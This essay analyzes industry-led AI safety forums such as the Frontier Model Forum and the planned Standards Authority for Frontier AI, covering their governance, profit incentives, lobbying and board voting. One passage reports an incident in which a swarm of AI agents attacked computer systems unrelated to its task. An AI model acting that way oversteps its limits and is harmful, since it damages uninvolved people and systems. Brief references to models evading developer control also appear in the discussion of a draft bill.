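# Industry-led AI safety forums: governance, transparency, accountability and the pull of profit

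## What an industry-led AI safety forum is and which ones exist

An industry-led AI safety forum is an organization that AI companies set up, fund and run to share information about the dangers of their products and agree on how to handle them. The best-known example is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a US non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In September 2026, journalists reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning another, stronger body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

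The main argument for letting companies do this work is that they have the means to do it. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US policy institute, pointed out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that testing an advanced model requires access to the model, up-to-date methods and the developers' own talent, and that the US government currently has none of these but could acquire them. The argument against is that companies would be writing rules to restrain themselves while competing with each other for customers and investors.

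### Frontier AI, frontier developers and their promises

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because these models change every few months, the term is awkward to use in a membership rule or a statute.

Companies have tended to define a frontier model by comparing models with each other. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders' joint announcement of July 2023, defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Taken literally, that excludes every model on the market, including the founders' own. The Frontier Model Forum now uses a looser test for membership. A general-purpose model counts if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. A company can therefore trail the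 leader by several months and still qualify. The forum chose the wider definition to bring in more organizations with something to contribute.

Legislators have preferred to measure the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10^25 FLOP in EU law and 10^26 in the laws of California and New York. A company can work out its model's count before anyone tests the model. But the count is a crude proxy, since two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ a good deal in what they can do.

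A frontier developer is a company that builds frontier AI models. Khan put the number of these frontier labs at roughly five in June 2026.

A public-interest commitment is a company's published promise to serve safety or the public, for instance by letting outsiders test a model before release. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Microsoft and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) signed agreements in May 2026 that let the US government test their powerful models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, does the testing. Other commitments are just a paragraph on a company website. Usually no law required the company to make the promise, and if the company changes its mind, the promise holds only if someone has the power to enforce it.

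### Four kinds of body

Bodies that companies form among themselves differ a great deal in how much of that power they have. From weakest to strongest, the main kinds are:

- A discussion club brings people from rival firms into one room, and can make a member do nothing except, perhaps, keep a confidence.
- A trade association promotes the shared interests of an industry, and can make a member pay its dues and meet the conditions of membership, on pain of expulsion.
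- A standards body writes technical specifications, and can make a member follow them only if the member wants to claim compliance or carry a certificate.
- A supervised self-regulatory organization, or supervised SRO, writes binding rules that a government agency must approve or can overturn, and can make a member open its books, pay a fine or leave the business.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms, is the supervised SRO that comes up most often in debates about AI. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join it. Otherwise, a firm that disliked a fine could resign. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can set aside its penalties. Without this oversight, no outsider could stop members from weakening a rule that had begun to hurt them.

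A standards body has no comparable powers, but it can gain a lot of influence, because a firm that ignores a standard loses business once customers, insurers or legislators start asking for it. Some standards bodies are very large. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which works on open standards for AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf), reported 305 members in October 2026, less than a year after its launch. They include the Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada. Much of the foundation's work is on interoperability, which means getting products from different makers to work together, and nearly every firm benefits from that. Safety standards are harder to agree on because they can delay a member's product launch.

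The FMF ranks low on this scale. It is legally a trade association, and it mostly publishes guidance and gives members a confidential channel for talking to each other. SAFA would rank higher, though it is unclear how much. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies modeled it on FINRA, which the SEC oversees, but plan to do without government oversight and have not set out any enforcement powers.

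### The Frontier Model Forum

The four founding companies announced the FMF on July 26, 2023, and named Chris Meserole its executive director that October. Other bodies already worked on related problems, including the Partnership on AI, whose members also include civil society groups. The founders said they would look for ways to support these bodies, but they also wanted one that drew on the developers' own technical knowledge.

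Their announcement listed four objectives:

- to advance safety research, and with it independent, standardized evaluations of what models can do and how safe they are;
- to identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models, and to help the public understand the technology;
- to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies;
- to support uses of AI against large social problems, such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats.

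In the first year they planned to work on best practices, research and information sharing, with an early focus on a public library of tests and benchmarks. They also promised a charter and an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives".

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists the forum's three current mandates: to identify best practices and support standards development, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. Under the science mandate, the forum manages what remains of the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the founding companies and several philanthropies paid into.

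Most of the 2023 program remains in that list, but the applications to climate and cancer are gone, as is the aim of helping the public understand AI. All three mandates now mention "security" alongside "safety". In 2023 the founders spoke of safety standards for "a wide range of potential risks", but the forum has since narrowed its focus to significant risks to public safety and security, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks.

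Khan noticed the same narrowing in a proposal for federal legislation that OpenAI published in 2026. The proposal's idea of safety covered catastrophes but left out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, the harms behind most AI regulation. She called this choice defensible, because catastrophes are the worst outcomes, but also convenient, because it shifts the burden from developers to government. Her second point applies less to the FMF, because a private forum with a narrow remit doesn't shift any burden to government. The FMF's remit does, however, exclude the harms that cost AI companies money to prevent in everyday business. But a small organization that took on every harm from AI would probably do little about any of them.

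The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a business league under section 501(c)(6) of the US Internal Revenue Code, which also covers chambers of commerce and real-estate boards. A business league exists to promote its members' common business interest. It is exempt from federal income tax, but may not run an ordinary business for profit or pass its earnings to private individuals. A charity, which falls under section 501(c)(3), has to serve a public purpose instead. The FMF states that it provides public benefits and does not lobby. It chose not to lobby, since the tax code gives business leagues wide freedom to do so. Its claim to provide public benefits is a statement of intent, because its tax status does not oblige its board to put the public's interests ahead of its members'.

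The Frontier Model Forum stays out of lobbying but still gives its views to officials. Its *Publications*, a dated list of its output, shows five written comments to the US government between September 2024 and March 2026, and testimony to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity in June 2026. Federal disclosure law generally does not count public comments or committee testimony as lobbying. The same list has 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports, all of them guidance, on subjects from red teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) to the security of AI agents.

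Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on May 20, 2024, bringing its membership to six. The forum said that to join, they had to show that they were building toward or deploying frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into the process. Its December 2025 annual report lists one board member from each of the same six companies, and its announcements show no new members up to early September 2026. As far as the public record shows, the forum still had six members in December 2026. xAI, which had agreed to government testing in May, was not one of them.

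### How 2026 changed the picture

For most of three years the FMF was the main place where frontier developers worked together on safety. In 2026 several developers began to propose something with more authority. Between June and September, their proposals shifted from federal law to self-regulation.

- June 2: OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law, in the same week as a White House executive order on voluntary government review of models before release. The blueprint would make testing by CAISI compulsory, but Khan noted that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.
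- June 10: Anthropic published a framework of its own. It took the Federal Aviation Administration as its pattern, and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.
- July 14: Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body on the lines of FINRA. The exact date comes from a Chinese financial news site, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).
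- September 13: The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* brought the news that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a joint standards body. The day before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.
- September 15: OpenAI confirmed the talks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
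- September 24: The name SAFA appeared in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, along with the hope of a launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.
- September 29: President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

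No launch of SAFA had come to public notice by early December 2026.

In its June blueprint, OpenAI wrote that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone—must ultimately determine the rules". By late September it was helping to plan a body in which the government would have no part. OpenAI had not necessarily changed its mind. Stan reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, and that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's longer Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government went any further.

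On that account, self-regulation was the fallback. Some caution is warranted because the account comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter and is flattering to the companies involved.

The companies behind these efforts also overlap only partly. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are involved in all three, as members of the FMF, planners of SAFA and signatories of the September accord. Meta belongs to the FMF and signed the accord but is not among the planners of SAFA. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the FMF, but their names do not appear on the accord. Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but are not FMF members. A company that wants to look cooperative therefore has some choice about which effort to join, and what it would have to do differs considerably between them.

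### The questions any such body has to answer

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs in September 2026 of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post quoted by The Straits Times, he wrote that nobody doubts the need for guardrails, but that people disagree about who drafts them, who has a seat at the table and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere competes with those labs, so he has his own interests here. His questions are still fair, and in practical terms they come to about six.

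Who decides? At the FMF it is an operating board of people who work for the member companies.

The FMF's members fund it through fees. Hassabis expected that industry would also have to provide most of the money for a stronger body, because large-scale testing needs scarce talent and a great deal of computing power.

According to 李, SAFA's planners do not expect to evaluate Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, and some people in the industry worry that these developers will find it hard to help write the standards.

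What do the members disclose? They may tell each other about a dangerous flaw and still tell the public nothing, sometimes for good reasons.

The companies in these forums are competitors, so a promise among them to hold back a product may not be lawful. Whatever the motive, it can look much like an agreement to restrict supply.

Trump described the September accord as "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he also planned to consult with industry and then name someone to oversee it.

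## How profit and competition pull against safety promises

The companies that signed the September accord promised internal controls and outside audits, which cost money and can delay a product. Whether a company keeps such promises depends partly on its leaders and also on how much the promises cost. For a frontier developer, that cost can build up in several steps.

A company that tests a new model thoroughly will usually release it later than one that doesn't. In the meantime, customers who want the best model buy a rival's. Thomas (2026) argued in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the company also risks losing the investors it needs to pay for the computing power behind its next model. A delay of a few months can therefore set a company back for much longer.

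Rushing also puts the company at risk, since a disaster caused by its model could ruin it. But most of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers an attacker shuts down with the model's help. Courts can make the company pay for some of that harm, but never more than it owns. A company worth $100 billion stands to lose no more from a $2 trillion disaster than from a $200 billion one. Thomas expects AI companies to discount their liability for catastrophes for this reason.

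In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay calling for slower development, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute (Amodei, 2026).

### An example with two companies

Suppose two companies are about to release competing models. Each can be careful and finish its tests first, or be fast and cut them short. The illustrative figures below give each company's profit, in billions of dollars, from one round of releases.

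| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 13 |
| **A is fast** | A earns 13, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If B is careful, A earns 10 by being careful and 13 by being fast. If B is fast, A earns 6 by being careful and 8 by being fast. So A earns more by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both choose to be fast and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even when managers would much rather be careful, because a company that is careful alone earns 2 less than if it had been fast too. A promise between the two companies to be careful doesn't help, because it doesn't change the profits in the table.

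The numbers are favorable to self-regulation in one respect, because both companies prefer a careful industry to a hasty one. If the two 8s were 11s, the companies would be better off if both rushed, however much the public suffered. A forum run by its members can help where haste hurts the members themselves, but they have no commercial reason to stop haste that hurts only other people.

A penalty can remove the incentive to rush. If a company that rushes is caught with probability *q* and fined *s* billion dollars, it pays *q* × *s* billion dollars on average. Rushing gains a company $3 billion when its rival is careful and $2 billion when its rival also rushes, so an average penalty of $3 billion makes being careful at least as profitable in both cases. The fine has to be $15 billion if inspectors catch a fifth of breaches, but only about $3.3 billion if they catch nine in ten.

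The fast company earned 13, so a body that rarely catches anyone might struggle to collect the fine of 15 it would need. With better inspection, a fine less than a quarter as large would have the same effect. If a trade association can only expel a member, its penalty *s* is in effect the value of membership to that member, which is probably much less than the value of a lead in the market.

A penalty slightly too small to deter two competing companies from rushing will probably deter only one of them. With an expected penalty of 2.5, a company facing a careful rival earns 10.5 by rushing and 10 by taking care, while a company facing a fast rival earns 5.5 by rushing and 6 by taking care. The company that rushes pays an occasional fine but still earns more than the careful one.

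Companies release models repeatedly, so even without fines they can punish each other for rushing. Suppose each company is careful until the other rushes, and then rushes in every later round. A company that rushes first gains 3 once and loses 2 in every later round. If a dollar of next round's profit is worth *d* dollars to it today, the later losses add up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which reaches 3 when *d* is 0.6. Both companies therefore stay careful only if each values a dollar of next round's profit at 60 cents or more today.

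Interest rates alone would put *d* above the threshold, at more than 0.9 for releases a few months apart. But *d* must also allow for the chance that no comparable next round takes place. If a company sees an even chance that a rival will take a permanent lead, or that its own money will run out, its *d* can be no higher than 0.5. The companies also have to notice a breach quickly. If one can rush for two rounds before the other finds out, the threshold rises to about 0.77.

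Amodei's September essay gives some reason to think *d* is falling. He reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. If a small lead now grows by itself, a company may care more about winning this round than about later retaliation.

### The sums at stake

Anthropic's filings for its initial public offering (IPO, its first sale of shares to the public) show how much depends on continued growth, though no company publishes what it would lose by delaying a model.

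Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). But quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power it had bought on expensive short-term contracts. It also reported that lower prices on new model versions and discounts for customers had cost it about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters. Nolan suggested that rivals' price cuts may have prompted these reductions.

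Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. At its third-quarter rate, the company takes in $68 billion a year, so the $70 billion would use up all its revenue if it stopped growing. The full commitment equals about 13 years of revenue at that rate. To pay these bills, Anthropic has to keep releasing models that customers prefer to its competitors' models.

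At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its IPO in November raised another $81.3 billion, a record, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* compares with the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic could probably afford to hold back a model for several months, though a delay would threaten its growth well before it threatened its survival.

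Shareholders, however, have paid for growth, and they can now change their minds daily. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They had lost about an eighth of their opening value in a single day, without any news of a delayed model.

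Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, accepted that companies might keep regulating themselves out of altruism if they had a few private owners willing to give up some of their returns. Anthropic fitted that description better before its IPO, but it is still a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

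### Why companies want a forum all the same

Competitors still have commercial reasons to set up a forum. What the public gets from it depends a good deal on which reason prevails.

Joining a safety forum can help a company's reputation by giving it a credential to show customers, recruits and officials who worry about AI. The credential is useful to everyone if the forum admits only companies that meet a demanding standard and lets outsiders check that they still meet it. If companies only have to sign up and pay a fee, a careless company gets the same credential as a careful one, and people who might have pressed the careless company to improve may leave it alone.

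Companies also fear each other's accidents. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with its task. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote in October that stronger state laws were imminent after a summer of such incidents and of warnings from employees. Those laws would bind companies that had no part in the accidents, so in a sense the accidents affected their business too. Each company has a reason to help its rivals avoid accidents, for instance by warning them of a flaw, which also benefits the public. But legislators respond only to accidents they hear about, so the members of a forum also share an interest in keeping accidents quiet.

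Lenox considered the threat of government regulation the most obvious pressure on an industry to regulate itself. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modeled this pressure. In the model, consumers can campaign for a law, but doing so takes time and money. Companies can prevent the campaign by adopting voluntary measures good enough that it is no longer worth the effort.

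Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 4. If the companies offer voluntary measures worth 6, the law would add only 4, so nobody has a reason to campaign. The public gets 6, the same as it would have had from the law after paying for the campaign, and the companies avoid the stricter rules. If the campaign would cost 9, the companies need to offer only 1.

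Voluntary measures of this kind can have real effects. Maxwell and colleagues used the membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms released fewer toxic chemicals as that threat grew. The public benefits as long as the threat is credible, but does badly if companies drop their measures once it has passed, or if their own lobbying makes a law so hard to pass.

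*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) models a less hopeful situation, in which political opposition has already made an environmental tax impossible and only a weak voluntary agreement remains. SAFA's reported origins look more like this, because federal oversight had already stalled and the companies had no strong federal rule to head off. State laws and bills in Congress are still a threat, though, and the companies may hope that SAFA will weaken the case for them.

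Critics most often suspect a fourth motive, which is to make life harder for competitors. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed how a dominant firm can profit from a burden that it also has to carry. When costs rise for its smaller rivals, they produce less, and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. At the output it started with, the price increase in their model works out as:

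price increase = *c* / (1 + *e* / ((1 − *m*) × *f*))

Here *c* is the increase in the rivals' cost of producing one more unit, and *m* is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities *e* and *f* measure how strongly demand and the rivals' output, respectively, respond to price. If the dominant firm has 60% of the market, *e* is 1 and *f* is 2, then a rule that costs the rivals an extra $9 per unit raises the price by $4. The dominant firm profits from the rule as long as complying costs it less than $4 per unit.

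Salop and Scheffman pointed out that a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. For example, a rule might require AI developers to be able to withdraw a model after release. A company that runs its models on its own servers can do this easily, but one that lets people download its models cannot withdraw the copies they already have.

Such a rule might still be good. Salop and Scheffman measured economic welfare as consumers' gains plus firms' profits, and on that measure a rule does harm if it raises costs and prices without making the product more attractive. The measure leaves out bystanders, the main people a rule against catastrophes would protect. The public gains if the rule lowers the risk to bystanders enough to justify higher prices and fewer suppliers. Judging whether it does requires evidence about the risk, which the dominant firm is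 often best placed to supply.

Economists disagree about how often this strategy works. In a later working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Coate and Kleit accepted the theory but called its practical uses "extremely limited" and argued that the facts of two well-known cases did not fit it. Thomas doubts that the strategy matters much for frontier AI, because a model already costs billions of dollars and the expense of compliance would keep few companies out. He is probably right about the expense, but his argument doesn't cover rules that some kinds of model cannot meet at any price.

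An agreed slowdown can also favor whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei made his proposal while Anthropic was winning the race, preparing its IPO and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf accepted that an unregulated race for customers and investors is dangerous, but objected to letting the industry, and especially its leading company, decide how fast everyone should go.

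### Members' own lobbying

The FMF does not lobby, but its members lobby in their own names. A company can therefore support high standards inside the forum while asking Congress for something weaker. Anthropic was accused of this in October 2026, after Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the draft bill's main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent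 risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

Hashim compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and found it much weaker:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them and license them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome and cheapest audits.
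- To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.
- The draft would override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
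- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stricter.

Hashim also said the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including good provisions on company security and on handling AI systems that escape containment. Overall, though, he thought Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. In the two-company example, Bullock's undemanding auditors would lower *q*, the chance that anyone catches a breach, so the fine needed to deter one would rise.

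The ban on new standards is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had written. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions trying to keep up with AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Anthropic's draft would have allowed only the slowest of those institutions to tighten the rules in future.

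*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply to the critics from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that policymakers had asked what the company's published framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the wording on state laws, which he said the company wanted to override only in return for a very strong federal standard. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to revisit them. He defended the role of the courts because the power to halt a model is substantial and the government might abuse it, but he said the bar should not be so high that the government could never use the power when it was needed.

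Cimino had compared the court procedure to emergency orders on workplace safety and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, objected that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards. He wrote that Anthropic's choice looked like putting its business interests first.

Anthropic might have wanted a judge involved even if it cared nothing for profit. Earlier in 2026 the government had taken down one of its models, Fable 5, in what Mowshowitz himself called a "terrible ad hoc fashion", and Hashim described the draft as the work of a company targeted by a capricious executive branch. Whatever the motive, the draft took more care to protect Anthropic from the government than to protect the public from a dangerous model.

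Anthropic's account of the draft also shifted. In October a spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented the company's framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". In December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei acknowledged mistakes, saying he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its intended task.

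By then, Amodei (2026) had published a more demanding list in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In November, he called for legislation that would put evaluators inside the companies and set a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Cimino had said in October that Anthropic was still working out whether and how ideas like these could become policy language.

### Whether safety also sells

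Amodei argues in his November essay that safety can also bring in business. Many people joined Anthropic, he writes, because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice once a few recruits have done so. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and considers it a powerful way to counteract the race to the bottom, which he describes as very real.

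In the two-company example, a reward for care works like a penalty for haste. Suppose customers can tell a careful company from a fast one with probability *q*, and that when they can, the careful company takes *v* billion of profit from the fast one. Care then pays when *q* × *v* is at least 3. So Amodei could be right if the reward is large and the difference is easy to see.

Both conditions hold best for the kinds of safety that customers notice themselves. A business will pay more for an AI agent that doesn't delete its files or leak its data, and it will soon find out if the agent does. It has much less reason to pay for a lower risk of an engineered epidemic, because it would bear only a tiny share of that harm and would get the same protection if other customers paid. It also can't easily check how well a developer has tested for that risk. Yet the FMF concentrates on catastrophes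 of this sort.

The evidence that safety helps a company commercially is weak. Amodei is describing his own company's recruitment. AP reported that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier. This shows that a company known for caution can grow extremely fast, but customers may have chosen it because they liked the models.

The quarrel over the draft bill is better evidence that reputation matters. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported on October 20 that Anthropic, long seen as the safety-minded laboratory, was on the defensive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported the same day that the company would change the text. Criticism led to this decision in four days. But the criticism could begin only after someone leaked the draft, and much of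 what a developer does before releasing a model never leaks.

Amodei's own plan suggests that the commercial rewards for safety do not extend to slower development. Anthropic agreed to take in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, which need not delay a release. But for limits on the pace of development, he wanted the industry to act together, so that developers could work on safety without "sacrificing commercial advantage". If customers favored the slower company, it would have no advantage to sacrifice. According to Thomas, Anthropic made a similar point when it gave up an earlier safety guarantee, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

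Amodei also writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead, for the sake of its mission. If so, some companies will give up revenue for safety out of conviction, but the market did not reward them for that caution. He concedes that the Race to the Top works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A developer that hopes to improve its rivals by example therefore has to stay ahead of them, which means it has to keep releasing models.

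## How a forum makes decisions and who pays for it

A developer that has to keep releasing models will sometimes dislike what a safety forum proposes. Whether the forum can go ahead anyway depends largely on who votes on its board and who pays its staff. At the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the member companies have all the votes and fund its operations.

### From working group to publication

Each member company has one seat on the FMF's operating board, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. The forum's four technical workstreams cover biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems themselves, and frontier AI frameworks, which are documents that set out how developers will manage the most severe risks.

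The biology workstream shows most clearly how a publication comes about. In its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum describes bi-monthly meetings of a working group of internal and external biosafety experts. Their discussions helped shape three issue briefs between December 2024 and May 2025. One classifies biological safety tests, another proposes how widely to share the results, and the third discusses when a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. The forum presents the sharing proposal as preliminary thinking across its member firms, and the threshold as an emerging industry consensus. Outsiders can therefore learn from these briefs what the companies already more or less agree on, while an idea that one company strongly opposes probably has to wait.

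The Frontier Model Forum's annual report doesn't identify who approves text before the forum publishes it. Neither the report nor the forum's governance page, as it stood in September 2026, includes the board's voting rules, its minutes or a conflict-of-interest policy. The forum may well have all three. As a tax-exempt organization, it must file an annual return, Form 990, and show it to anyone who asks. The return must state how many voting board members are independent, whether the forum keeps records of board meetings and whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but the forum doesn't have to publish the records or the policy.

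The forum does publish the names and job titles of its board members. These are the six in the annual report for 2024–2025:

| Company | Board member | Job title |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
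| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Judging by their titles, at least four of the six work in policy or public affairs: Sellitto, Larter, Zvyagina and Baker. Crampton's job sounds closer to internal oversight, and Foster's is unclear from her title. None of the titles suggests that its holder trains models or decides when to release them.

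People who deal with governments for a living make sensible directors for a body that writes guidance, since officials are among its main readers. They also know what wording their companies will accept. But if the board wanted members to delay a release, most directors would probably have to persuade someone more senior at their own companies. A director who voted against their employer's wishes would also be taking a personal risk, because the employer decides their pay and promotion.

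### The advisory board

When the Frontier Model Forum launched in 2023, it promised an advisory board to help guide its strategy and priorities. In 2024 the Forum still wrote on its website that a global advisory board "will" inform its work, with members including leaders from academia and civil society. By September 2026 that sentence was no longer on the page, and the annual report lists no advisers.

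The future tense in 2024 suggests nobody had started work by then. The forum may never have appointed the advisory board, or may have appointed one later and let it lapse.

An advisory board would have had no vote on the operating board, so its absence doesn't change who decides. But it would have given outsiders a regular view of the forum's priorities and a chance to object to them, and a well-known adviser who resigned in protest could have embarrassed the members. The outside experts who attend working groups can influence a particular document, but that gives them no say over which subjects the forum takes up.

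### Counting the votes

If the FMF's board decides by simple majority, a proposal needs four of the six votes. Any three companies could then block a proposal, assuming every company votes independently.

The companies are not entirely independent of each other, though. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI. An investor has a reason to oppose a rule that would hurt its investment, even if the rule would leave its own products alone. If the investors always voted with the companies they had invested in, the votes would fall into three groups:

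- Amazon, Google and Anthropic, with three votes
- Microsoft and OpenAI, with two votes
- Meta, with one vote

Amazon, Google and Anthropic could then block any proposal by voting together, and could pass one with the support of either Meta or Microsoft and OpenAI as a pair. Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta could block a proposal together but could never pass one, since they have only three votes between them. Microsoft and OpenAI would therefore have no more influence than Meta, despite having twice as many votes.

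If a proposal needed five of the six votes to pass, Microsoft and OpenAI together could also block it. If it needed all six, every company would have a veto.

Such disciplined voting is an extreme case. Google sells models that compete with Anthropic's, so it might welcome a rule that was awkward for Anthropic. Microsoft competes with OpenAI for some customers. Investing in a company also doesn't necessarily give the investor any control over its vote. But shared financial interests could decide a close vote on a board this small.

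Adding eight independent directors, meaning directors with no material business tie to a member company, would give the board 14 seats, and a proposal would need eight votes to pass. The independent directors could adopt a rule that all six companies opposed, but only if all eight agreed. If one of them sided with the companies, the vote would tie at seven each and the rule would fail. The companies would need two independent directors to pass anything. Amazon, Google and Anthropic, which together could block any proposal on the smaller board, would need four other directors to join them.

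Adding a ninth independent director would bring the board to 15 seats, but a proposal would still need only eight votes. The independent directors could then pass a rule even if one of them dissented, and the companies would have to win over two of them to block it. On a board of any size, independent directors with a two-seat lead have to be unanimous to pass a proposal the companies oppose, while a three-seat lead allows one dissenter.

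### Two proposals for a stronger board

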